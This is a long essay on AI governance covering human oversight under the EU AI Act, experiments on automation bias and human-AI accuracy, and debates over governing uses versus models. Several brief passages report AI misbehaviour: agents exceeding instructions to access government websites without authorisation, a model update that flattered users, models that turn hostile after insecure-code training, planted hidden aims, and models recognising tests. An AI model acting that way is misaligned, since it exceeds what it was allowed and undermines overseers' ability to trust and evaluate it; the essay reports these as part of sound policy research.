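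Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that their participants showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow a model, rather than automation bias, and that participants overrode the fair model partly to suit their own discriminatory preferences. The second claim needs qualifying, because personal preferences influenced choices just as much when there was no AI, so the fair model neither increased nor reduced their influence.

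The stakes were also low, since the professionals earned around €5 each for choosing between strangers online and could not be sued for their choices. A real recruiter has more reason to take a warning about discrimination seriously, but also has to satisfy an employer. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, people said they represented their company's perspective and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's summary of the study, accepts that oversight is not enough on its own and may even perpetuate discrimination.

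Other experiments also found that reviewers adopt a model's bias. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people screened CVs for 16 occupations with help from a simulated AI that preferred applicants of certain races. Their choices mirrored the AI's bias, according to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*. The bias fell by 13% when participants first took a test meant to reveal their own unconscious prejudices. This suggests that making people aware of a bias removes only a small part of it, though the evidence about Article 14 is indirect because the test concerned racial bias and not over-reliance on AI. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes another experiment in which a model's score did not make people's decisions more accurate and in some conditions widened the racial disparity in them.

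### When a reviewer improves on the model

The power to override is useful only if people override the right outputs. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI with almost entirely new studies. The table gives the average effects in standard deviations, so +0.5 means the combination scored half a standard deviation higher.

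| | 2024 analysis | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| Results behind the second comparison | 370 | 171 |

People did better with AI's help, but on average the stronger of the two, person or AI, would have done better alone. The 2024 loss was concentrated in decisions between fixed options (−0.27), the kind that overseers under the AI Act will mostly review. In more than 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, much as the retailer's recruiter would.

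The average hides a large difference. When people alone were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both (+0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (−0.54). One set of experiments used the same design for different tasks, with these accuracy rates:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
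| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. The arithmetic shows how good they have to be. Write *a* for the AI's accuracy, *c* for the share of its wrong answers that the reviewer corrects, and *w* for the share of its right answers that the reviewer spoils. Then

accuracy together = *a*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *a*)*c*.

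This is higher than *a* only if *c*/*w* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*). With an AI that is right 73% of the time, the reviewer must be at least 2.7 times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to overturn a right one. At 90% accuracy the ratio is 9, and at 99% it is 99. A more accurate model is therefore harder for a reviewer to improve on, for the same reason that false alarms outnumber real ones when sepsis is rare. To reach 90% on the birds, people must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's mistakes. On the hotel reviews, they must have overturned at least 5% of its correct answers.

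Oversight can still be useful even if it lowers accuracy, because accuracy counts every mistake equally. Article 14 is meant to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and it could be worth introducing several harmless errors to prevent one wrongful arrest. But an organisation that relies on this argument should know how many errors of each kind its reviewers make.

Some evidence suggested that the losses might be fading. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on how people supervise AI, notes that the 2024 analysis found no overall loss or gain when restricted to studies from 2022 and 2023. The 2026 update makes it less likely that the losses are fading, although only a minority of its 1,955 results included a measurement of AI working alone. AI agents also searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

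The evidence on explanations, which are supposed to help overseers interpret outputs, has shifted a little in their favour. In the 2024 data, explanations made no significant difference. In the 2026 data, studies that provided them showed larger gains over people working alone, though this may reflect other features of those studies. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalysed the 2024 data and found that explanations looked promising when people were also told whether their decisions had been right. The Joint Research Centre's participants had explanations but complained that they got no such feedback.

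The 2026 update also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task. The retailer might let software check whether applicants have the required licence and leave the recruiter to judge their experience. The evidence for dividing work this way is more encouraging than the evidence for oversight as usually understood, in which a person reviews the AI's completed answer.

### Why reviewers let mistakes through

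Automation bias is only one reason a recruiter might approve a bad ranking. The recruiter might also lack the time to check it, have a manager who rewards speed, or have lost the skill to judge applicants unaided. These problems look the same in the records but have different remedies.

Experiments have found **automation bias**, but it is far from universal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds evidence of it in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, though its strength seems to depend on the task, the interface and how accountable people are. The report cites an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggested annotations, and those with a more favourable view of AI were less likely to correct its mistakes. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study had the opposite problem and ignored most of the advice.

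The evidence on **time pressure** is less direct. In the annotation experiment, people also corrected fewer mistakes when doing so took extra effort. Effort is not the same as a deadline, but both make it harder to disagree with the AI than to accept its answer. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes how approval of every decision turns into rubber-stamping when there are too many decisions. Suppose the recruiter has to review 240 rejections in an eight-hour day, or one every two minutes. If a real check takes ten minutes, the recruiter can do only 48. If 5% of the rejections are wrong, a random 48 would include two or three of the 12 mistakes.

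Incentives are a plausible cause, but most of the evidence is indirect. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in their framework for effective oversight, *Keeping an Eye on AI*, that productivity targets can reward quick acceptance of AI outputs. The interviews in which professionals put their company's interests first also suggest that incentives matter. However, the payments in that experiment rewarded people for following the AI, and they mostly did not follow it.

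**Loss of skill** is the least tested of the four in this research. A recruiter who only approves rankings may gradually forget how to assess a CV, but a single-sitting experiment can't detect this. Vaccaro and colleagues say their results don't establish how working with AI affects skills in the long run. If the problem is real, it would be most serious when the software fails and someone has to take over.

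Article 14 names only automation bias, which a provider can try to address through software design. The deployer sets workload and targets, which the law covers at most through the vague requirement to give overseers "necessary support". This is a serious omission, because the annotation experiment suggests that making mistakes easier to correct could help as much as changing how people feel about AI.

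An organisation can find out which problem it has by testing its reviewers. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for validating AI agents in drug development, treats human review as a control whose timing, effectiveness and failure modes need to be evaluated directly. The retailer could add known mistakes to the recruiter's queue. A lower catch rate on busy days would suggest time pressure, and a lower rate when the screen attributes a ranking to AI would suggest automation bias. The retailer could also check for declining skills by having the recruiter assess some applicants without the software every few months. With 50 planted mistakes, a catch rate of 60% would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so the retailer would need several months of tests to detect small changes.

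### Green's case against oversight rules

The legal and policy scholar Ben Green made a more fundamental objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), after surveying 41 such policies. Green argued that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them, so the policies can do harm as well as fail.

A rule requiring human oversight can legitimise a flawed algorithm and shift responsibility to a person with little power over it. For example, a government considering an algorithm that might be inaccurate or unfair would struggle to justify letting it decide alone, so it might add a human reviewer. The reviewer provides reassurance but catches few errors, and the government adopts a system it might otherwise have rejected. When someone is harmed, the vendor and senior officials can blame the reviewer, who formally made the decision.

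Green proposed that an agency should first have to justify using the algorithm at all and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then review that case, and the agency would need democratic approval before adopting the system. In Amsterdam, the welfare recipients' council objected to the city building its model at all, and a rule like Green's would have given that objection much more weight.

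Later work supports parts of the argument. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) calls many common assumptions about human oversight overly optimistic and warns that organisations that accept them uncritically could violate people's rights. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that a system can redirect a reviewer's attention, confidence and sense of responsibility even when the reviewer makes the final decision. The paper proposes focusing instead on whether the person affected can understand and question the decision, which is also the purpose of the right to an explanation.

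The objection is less damaging to the AI Act than to a policy that relies on a reviewer alone, because Article 14 is one of several requirements for high-risk systems and is aimed particularly at risks that remain after a provider has met the others. But a provider that finds a bias late in development may be tempted to leave it for the reviewer to correct, and the Joint Research Centre's results suggest that the reviewer would not remove it.

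### Conditions for effective oversight

Gaube and colleagues accept much of Green's diagnosis. They warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do so. They define effective oversight as oversight that makes harm less frequent and less severe, and they set out conditions for achieving it. The examples in this table apply these conditions to the recruiter.

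| Condition | What the recruiter would need |
|---|---|
| The information is available | The full application and the software's confidence in its ranking, in time to act |
| The reviewer can notice what matters | A screen that highlights unusual cases, and enough time to look at them |
| The reviewer can interpret it | A clear standard for a wrong ranking, and feedback on past decisions |
| The reviewer is able to act | Authority, expertise, and willingness to disagree |
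| The action is feasible | An override that takes little effort, and another way to assess applicants if the software stops |

The last condition shows that a stop button guarantees little. If the retailer has dismissed everyone who used to read applications, stopping the software also stops hiring, so a recruiter will hesitate to press the button. The experiments described above tested people's willingness to reject a single output, which is far less disruptive than shutting down a system. Cases such as Amsterdam provide better evidence about stopping a system. The official who cancelled the welfare model there had the authority to do so and could return to the old process.

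Gaube and colleagues also argue that oversight usually needs several layers. Someone checks individual outputs as they arrive, others look for patterns over weeks or months, and compliance staff enforce legal and contractual duties. These layers are essential for detecting bias. If the software wrongly rejects 10% of suitable men and 12% of suitable women, a recruiter who sees 100 of each could not tell the gap from chance, but an analyst with data on 20,000 could.

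That analyst may need to know applicants' ethnicity or other sensitive facts. The July amendments help by letting deployers process such data in exceptional cases, where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Previously, the Act gave this permission only to providers of high-risk systems.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* similarly recommends matching the form of oversight to the stakes. People would approve individual decisions that exceed a certain value or affect vulnerable groups, and otherwise monitor the system and step in when something looks wrong. This would free up time for the decisions that need it most. But people become less vigilant when they watch a system that rarely fails, so monitoring also needs alerts that can distinguish a bad action from one that is merely unusual.

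These conditions are a good answer to the claim that oversight can't work, but the evidence for them as a set is limited. The conditions come from a 2025 seminar of researchers in computer science, psychology, law and other fields. Gaube and colleagues tried them out by filling in a template for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. They found problems this way, such as a risk in the hiring example that two designated overseers would each leave responsibility to the other, but they didn't measure whether harm fell. They also concede that real-time oversight may be infeasible when many AI agents interact.

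The framework fully meets Green's objection only if an organisation is willing to forgo the system when it finds that the conditions are not met. Article 14 does not require this. It requires the provider to make oversight possible, but a deployer whose reviewer is overworked can still claim to have appointed a competent person and given them authority.

Some financial regulators also have doubts about relying on a human in the loop. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported in May that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally, had suggested that retaining overall accountability is more important. This would help with Green's worry about blame if it means that a bank's senior managers answer for a system's results, whoever approved each decision. The managers would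 then have a reason to pay for enough reviewers, or to reject a system that nobody can oversee properly.

### Responsible for a decision, without the records

Accountability requires evidence, and the organisation that has to justify a decision often doesn't have it. *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (Jankov and Piernot, November 2026) points out that an AI-assisted decision usually comes from a chain of models, data sources, software services, business rules and people, with different companies controlling different parts. Businesses often log an AI service's inputs and outputs, but they often fail to log the model version, the instructions it received, the documents it retrieved or the threshold that turned a score into a result.

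Suppose the software ranks an applicant near the bottom in March, the recruiter approves the rejection, and the applicant complains of discrimination in December. The retailer has the application, the ranking and a record that the recruiter clicked "approve", but the vendor has since updated the model twice. Putting the application through the model again would show how the December version ranks it, which might be very different from the March ranking. Unless someone kept the March version and its settings, nobody can establish why the applicant was rejected, and the recruiter can't show that approving the ranking was reasonable.

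Article 26 of the AI Act only partly solves this by requiring deployers to keep a system's automatic logs for a period suited to its purpose, and at least six months. The duty covers only logs under the deployer's control, so it excludes records held only on the vendor's servers. Banks must keep the logs with the other documentation that financial law requires, but they face the same limit if the vendor never gives them the records.

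The July amendments added fines for breaching some of the duties in Article 25, which requires companies to share information along the supply chain. Those duties mainly help companies that build or substantially modify systems, so they do little for a retailer that only uses one. Trade secret protections also limit some of the duties, according to Eduverse's copy of the law, *Obligations of providers and deployers*.

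The retailer has to solve much of the problem before it buys the software, while it can still choose another vendor. It could require the vendor to attach a version number to every ranking, give notice of updates, keep old versions and settings for as long as applicants can bring claims, and provide the records on request. A small company may lack the bargaining power to get all of this.

The retailer also needs records of the oversight. The privacy professionals' association IAPP warns that companies tend to offer an organisational chart as evidence, which proves very little. It recommends recording who the reviewer is, what they can decide, what should make them intervene, whom they should alert and what happened when the system behaved abnormally. Even a complete record of approvals can be ambiguous. If the recruiter approved all 5,000 of last year's rankings, the software may have been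 excellent or the recruiter may have stopped reading them. Checking whether the recruiter caught planted mistakes would help the retailer tell which.

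## A proposal to govern uses instead of models

Some researchers want oversight to apply mainly to each use of AI, because a validator who examines only the software will miss other ways to improve decisions. A use includes the model, the task, the people who carry it out, the people it affects and the rules they all work under. For example, a retailer whose recruiter has two minutes for each application could make better decisions by hiring a second recruiter, without changing the software.

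US federal agencies already work partly this way. According to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, the Biden administration told them to manage the risks of individual "use cases" that affect people's rights or safety, and the Trump administration reissued the guidance in 2025. An agency that used one language model both to draft press releases and to sort benefit claims would have to assess two very different risks.

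### The phishing email

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known version of the argument in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), published in AI as Normal Technology. Their main example is a phishing email, which might say only that a deadline is close and ask the recipient to open an attachment. The attachment is malicious, but the model that writes the email is not given it. A developer would therefore have to stop the model from writing any emails to prevent it from writing phishing emails.

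Narayanan and Kapoor would put most defences where attacks arrive, using tools such as email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses. Developers commonly attack their own models to look for dangerous behaviour, a practice known as red teaming. Narayanan and Kapoor think this can't certify that a model is safe from misuse, but can give early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do. They want outsiders to lead it, because developers have a reason not to look for dangers they might be unable to remove. They would also judge each new model by its marginal risk, meaning how much it adds to what people can do with existing tools.

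Narayanan and Kapoor accept a few exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so developers should train models to refuse to make them. The essay is mainly about deliberate misuse, and they think their argument applies less strongly to bias and accidents.

For ordinary errors, though, base rates support much the same point. Nobody can say how reliable a fraud model's alerts are without knowing how common fraud is among the payments it will screen.

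The point about missing context is weaker now than in 2024. An AI agent that writes the email and builds the fake login page can identify their purpose and could refuse. But an attacker can still split the work between two agents.

*AI Safety Is a Category Error* (2026) illustrates the same view with a system that can output only "HotDog" or "Not HotDog", however capable the model inside it. This is a good argument for restricting what a model can do, but companies give agents wide access because that makes them useful. A limit outside the model also works only if the model can't get around it, and OpenAI's agents have exceeded their instructions and accessed government websites without authorisation.

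### Starting from the harm

The Knight First Amendment Institute essay distinguishes a harm, which is damage that has happened, from a hazard, which makes future harm possible. It argues that companies reduce hazards one component at a time while nobody checks whether harm falls. It compares this with the response to Hurricane Katrina. New Orleans got a $14.5 billion flood control system, but the broken levees were only one cause of the nearly 1,400 deaths, alongside weakened public services and other crumbling infrastructure.

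The essay works through the case of sexual images that people make or share without the subject's consent. Many organisations can intervene:

- companies that build datasets can remove such images before anyone trains a model on them;
- model developers can test for such outputs and block them;
- payment companies can stop serving sites that sell the images;
- search engines can remove copies that victims report; and
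- platforms must take the images down when a victim notifies them, under a 2025 federal law.

The essay assigns responsibilities according to expertise, independence, capacity to do the work, and how well an organisation represents the people affected. A model developer can block images, but groups that work with victims are better placed to say which images to block. The developer still has an important job, so this is an argument against relying on model controls alone.

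The essay makes four recommendations. Policymakers should map the people and technology that contribute to a harm. Organisations that deploy AI should assess the risks of their own uses rather than every risk the model might pose. Outsiders with relevant expertise should take part in decisions about risk. Governments and companies should pay for ways to test AI in real settings.

### Technology that works and does damage

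The research institute Data & Society has made a similar case to policymakers. *A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy* (Chen and Metcalf, 2024) traces the idea to a British coal mine after the Second World War. Miners there had worked in small, stable teams paid by weight. New machinery should have raised output, but it broke up the teams, and the resulting discontent and slowdowns wiped out the gains. Researchers from the Tavistock Institute concluded that the owner had to treat the machinery and the miners' social life as one system.

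A 2016 American law had a similar result. It required home care aides funded by Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, to log their activities in an app that tracks their location. Supporters wanted to reduce fraud and wasted time, but much of the aides' work doesn't divide into tasks an app can record. The aides felt burdened, watched and sometimes treated as criminals, and a more accurate tracker would not have helped.

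Chen and Metcalf also describe Sepsis Watch, a machine-learning system at Duke University's hospital. Its designers built it with doctors in mind and didn't foresee that nurses and technicians would do most of the operating and interpret most of its outputs. The system was effective partly because those staff found ways to fit it into the hospital's routines. A review of the model alone would have missed this work, and a hospital that adopted the model without similar staff might have got much worse results.

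Even a successful fix to a model can move harm elsewhere. OpenAI needed labelled examples to build a filter that reduced users' exposure to toxic language. It hired a contractor whose poorly paid workers in Kenya had to read material about sexual abuse and violence.

The companion document, *Answering Three Sociotechnical Questions* (Chen and Metcalf, 2024), is more forceful. It calls for an end to uses of AI that haven't proved effective in practice. It also calls for a ban on AI, however accurate, where the stakes are too high, such as in public benefits decisions and the criminal legal system. The first proposal is easier to defend. A ban regardless of accuracy assumes that people working without AI would do less damage, and Amsterdam's own test found that its caseworkers were biased too. But a ban would address the objection of the welfare clients' council there, which opposed the profiling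 itself.

The table applies the various proposals to the retailer's hiring software.

| Measure | Who proposes it | What the retailer might do |
|---|---|---|
| Map the whole system | Knight First Amendment Institute | List everyone who influences a ranking, including the manager who sets the recruiter's targets |
| Assess the impact with outsiders and workers | Knight First Amendment Institute, Chen and Metcalf | Ask applicants' groups and recruiters what could go wrong before signing a contract |
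| Test in the field | Knight First Amendment Institute, Chen and Metcalf | Compare hiring with and without the software for several months |
| Let people contest decisions | Chen and Metcalf | Have someone with the power to reinstate applicants reread disputed applications |
| Refuse or stop | Chen and Metcalf | Cancel the contract if the trial shows no benefit |
| Defend outside the model | Narayanan and Kapoor | Check for fake applications on arrival, without relying on AI developers to prevent them |

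Most of this costs more than a technical test, and the retailer would be judging a purchase that its managers may already favour. The outsiders matter most here, but only if the retailer has to act on what they find.

### What only a developer can do

The strongest practical argument for controlling models is that one model can serve thousands of uses. When an update made ChatGPT flatter its users, OpenAI could restore the old version for everyone. A school or clinic that used ChatGPT could have warned its own staff but could not have fixed the model.

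Suppose 1,000 organisations use a model with a serious fault, and a competent check finds the fault 90% of the time. If only the developer checks, there is a 10% chance that all 1,000 end up with a faulty model. If only the organisations check, and their checks are independent, about 100 of them will miss the fault. On average, 100 organisations are left with a faulty model either way. The developer needs only one check instead of 1,000, but if it misses the fault, every organisation is affected. If both check, the average falls to ten. Organisations that find the fault could also warn the others, provided there is somewhere to report it.

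Governing uses also depends on users complying with the rules. A criminal who downloads a model won't carry out an impact assessment, so society has to rely on controls in the model or defences at the target. An email scanner is a plausible defence against phishing, but defending a population against a new pathogen is much harder. In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that instructions for making pathogens were already on the internet and that the laboratory work was the hard part. Their claim was about the models of the time, and by their own standard of marginal risk, somebody has to test each new model to check whether it still holds.

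Finally, only developers control the original training. Betley and colleagues found that training a model to write insecure code could make it hostile on unrelated subjects, and a company that rents such a model cannot undo the training. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay itself cites research suggesting that filtering training data can be highly effective against some harms from models whose weights anyone can download.

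In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen (2024) replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its setting, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. Cullen is right, but the two sides disagree less than their titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor also say that red teaming and training models to behave well are useful. They mainly disagree about where most of the money and attention should go.

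### Gaps that research could narrow

Another defence of technical work is that governance often fails because nobody has built the tools it needs. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) sets out a research agenda for building them. It lists six things that people governing AI need to be able to do: assess systems, get access to them, verify claims about them, secure them, turn goals into technical requirements, and monitor the wider field. It then lists open problems in applying the first four to data, computing power, models and deployment.

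Testing, for example, is hard because testers can try only a tiny share of a model's possible inputs. GPT-2, an early language model, had a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, or pieces of text. That allows about 50,000²⁰, or 10⁹⁴, inputs just 20 tokens long, while the observable universe contains an estimated 10⁸⁰ particles. The worst behavior found in testing is therefore only a lower bound on how badly a model can behave. Better ways to search for the worst inputs would help, as would studying a model's internals.

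Tracing a behaviour to the training data is another open problem. One promising method requires training several versions of the model on different parts of the data, which is unlikely to be practical for the largest models. Reuel and colleagues also list verifiable audits as an open problem. A reliable way to prove which model an auditor tested would remove one reason for having to trust the developer.

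Their agenda also supports use-centred governance, because it includes measuring the effects of AI after deployment and giving researchers access to user logs without exposing private information. A hospital, for example, can't learn much from field testing if its vendor withholds the logs.

Reuel and colleagues call many of the proposed tools speculative and write that solving every problem on their list would not solve AI governance. Some goals also conflict, such as giving outsiders broad access to a model and keeping it secure. They regard work on the social setting as complementary to their own.

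Progress so far has been uneven. The replacement face-search algorithm removed the measured differences between groups at suitable settings, and auditors can now sometimes find a planted aim by reading a model's activations. But models have also become better at recognising tests, and newer models can reopen gaps that research has narrowed.

### Kroll's objection

In *The fallacy of inscrutability*, the computer scientist Joshua Kroll (2018) disputes the premise that opacity comes from the technology. Kroll argues that an organisation that deploys a system has decided the system is good enough for some purpose. The organisation must have had reasons for that decision, and other people can examine them even if nobody can follow the system's calculations.

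Kroll describes two ways to do this. One is to study the design, including who set the requirements, which alternatives they considered and why they rejected them. The other is to study the inputs, outputs and results, as ProPublica did when it found unequal error rates in the COMPAS tool. A credit model might learn, for example, that well-dressed applicants tend to repay. A reviewer can see without tracing the calculation that nice clothes don't make anyone creditworthy and that applicants could easily exploit the rule, so the lender should reject the model.

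If an organisation can't answer such questions, Kroll blames its choices. It may have applied machine learning to data without deciding what the result should capture. Kroll calls this malpractice, and says the same of failing to make a system's outputs reproducible when they should be. On this view, the vendor that kept no copy of the model behind a rejected job application would have no excuse, because computers can be built to repeat what they did.

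Several of the earlier cases fit this argument. Dun & Bradstreet could have told its customer far more about the credit score than it did. The Home Office refused to disclose the threshold police used for face searches. Anyone could have asked Epic what its model counted as sepsis, and the answer would have revealed a serious problem without any study of the parameters.

Kroll's comparison with aircraft is less convincing. Engineers who provide strong safety guarantees for complex aircraft begin with properties that must always hold, such as a control surface moving whenever the pilot moves the control. Nobody can write an equally exact property for recognising sepsis or giving good advice. Studying inputs and outputs also works less well when a model can detect that it is being tested. Kroll concedes that audits can't guarantee a full account of how a system works, and that the people who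 need the design records usually can't get them.

The objection also assumes a system built for a specific purpose. A general language model has no such purpose, but a bank that uses it to answer questions about mortgages does. Kroll's questions are therefore often easier to answer about a use than about a model, which is a good reason to ask them about uses. A reviewer can also learn more from the answers than from an explanation given to one applicant. Kroll opposes relying on a right to explanation partly because it doesn't address unfairness between groups, which no single applicant can see.

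### How much anyone knows about what works

Research on governance contains far more proposals than tests. Of the 68 papers in the review by Birkstedt and colleagues, 61 were conceptual, four were literature reviews and only three were empirical. The review listed the effectiveness of ethical principles and regulation among the main gaps in knowledge. The imbalance is large, even allowing for the limits of the review's search, which ended in 2021 and left out medical databases, so it would have missed trials of hospital alarms.

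A newer review of the engineering side, *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026), analysed 44 studies of ways to put principles such as fairness and accountability into practice. The studies describe many controls, including drift alarms, tamper-evident records and automatic checks that block a release when evidence is missing. Few of the studies show that a control worked over a long period in real use. They cover human oversight less than auditing, and few describe how to assign responsibility or fit people's decisions into the process.

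The reviewers found an "Aspiration–Practice Gap" between the controls that researchers propose and those that developers adopt. One study they cite examined 85 open-source projects that used tools for fairness, privacy or explanation. Even in these projects, developers mostly logged ordinary technical information and seldom kept fairness measures or results for subgroups. A second study, of 53,925 open-source projects, found that simple tools for tracking experiments were much more widely used than tools for checking models after deployment.

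Nirujan and colleagues attribute the gap to several causes:

- the controls often require developers to restructure their software;
- it is unclear who should define, run and maintain them, and there may be little reward for doing so;
- monitoring produces alarms that don't say what went wrong or what to do, so some teams ignore them or switch them off;
- documents that people write by hand go out of date as the model changes; and
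- principles such as fairness don't tell a developer what to measure or when to intervene.

Open-source projects may be a poor guide to banks, which must satisfy examiners. The choice of studies also depended partly on judgement. When two reviewers separately decided which full papers to include, their agreement scored 0.28, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and they settled their differences by discussion. Even so, the findings weaken the case that better tools will be enough. For ordinary machine learning, many organisations would gain more from using existing tools than from better ones. The technical gaps matter more for the newest language models, for which even a willing company may have no reliable test.

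They are also a problem for the use-centred proposal. A company that won't save a fairness score is unlikely to organise months of field trials and consult the people affected, unless somebody requires it.

There is little evidence that use-level measures reduce harm. In another policy brief, Data & Society (2024) writes that "early research" shows significantly better outcomes when developers build social considerations into the development and testing of AI, but that is a broad conclusion to draw from such research. The Duke study explains how staff made an alarm work but doesn't measure how many patients benefited. Amsterdam's live pilot probably prevented harm, since its results led the city to cancel the model, but it is one case.

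Human review, the most common use-level control, has a poor record. Reviewers in the Commission's experiment adopted a model's bias, and inspectors found police officers acting on face matches without making enough further enquiries. Model-level fixes have produced clearer gains, such as the lower rate of flattery in GPT-5, partly because a developer can run the same test before and after a change. A hospital that changes its alarm, staffing and training together can't easily tell which change helped.

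Counting harm is difficult at any level. *When AI Fails, What Actually Failed?* (Santoro, 2026) describes a "denominator problem", in which hardly anyone counts AI harms against the number of occasions on which they could have occurred. Suppose one employer upholds 30 complaints about 2,000 decisions made with its hiring software, and another upholds 60 complaints about 20,000 decisions. The second employer has twice as many upheld complaints but a lower rate, 0.3% against 1.5%.

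Even these rates could mislead, because an employer that makes it easy to complain will receive more complaints. Judging employers by complaints alone would penalise those that adopted the use-centred advice. A fairer comparison would have independent reviewers examine a random sample of each employer's decisions, including those nobody contested.

A large organisation could test the proposal. A national employment service, for example, could introduce an appeals process and longer review times in randomly chosen offices while every office used the same model. If independent reviewers then found fewer wrongful refusals in those offices than in the others, the difference could not have come from the model.
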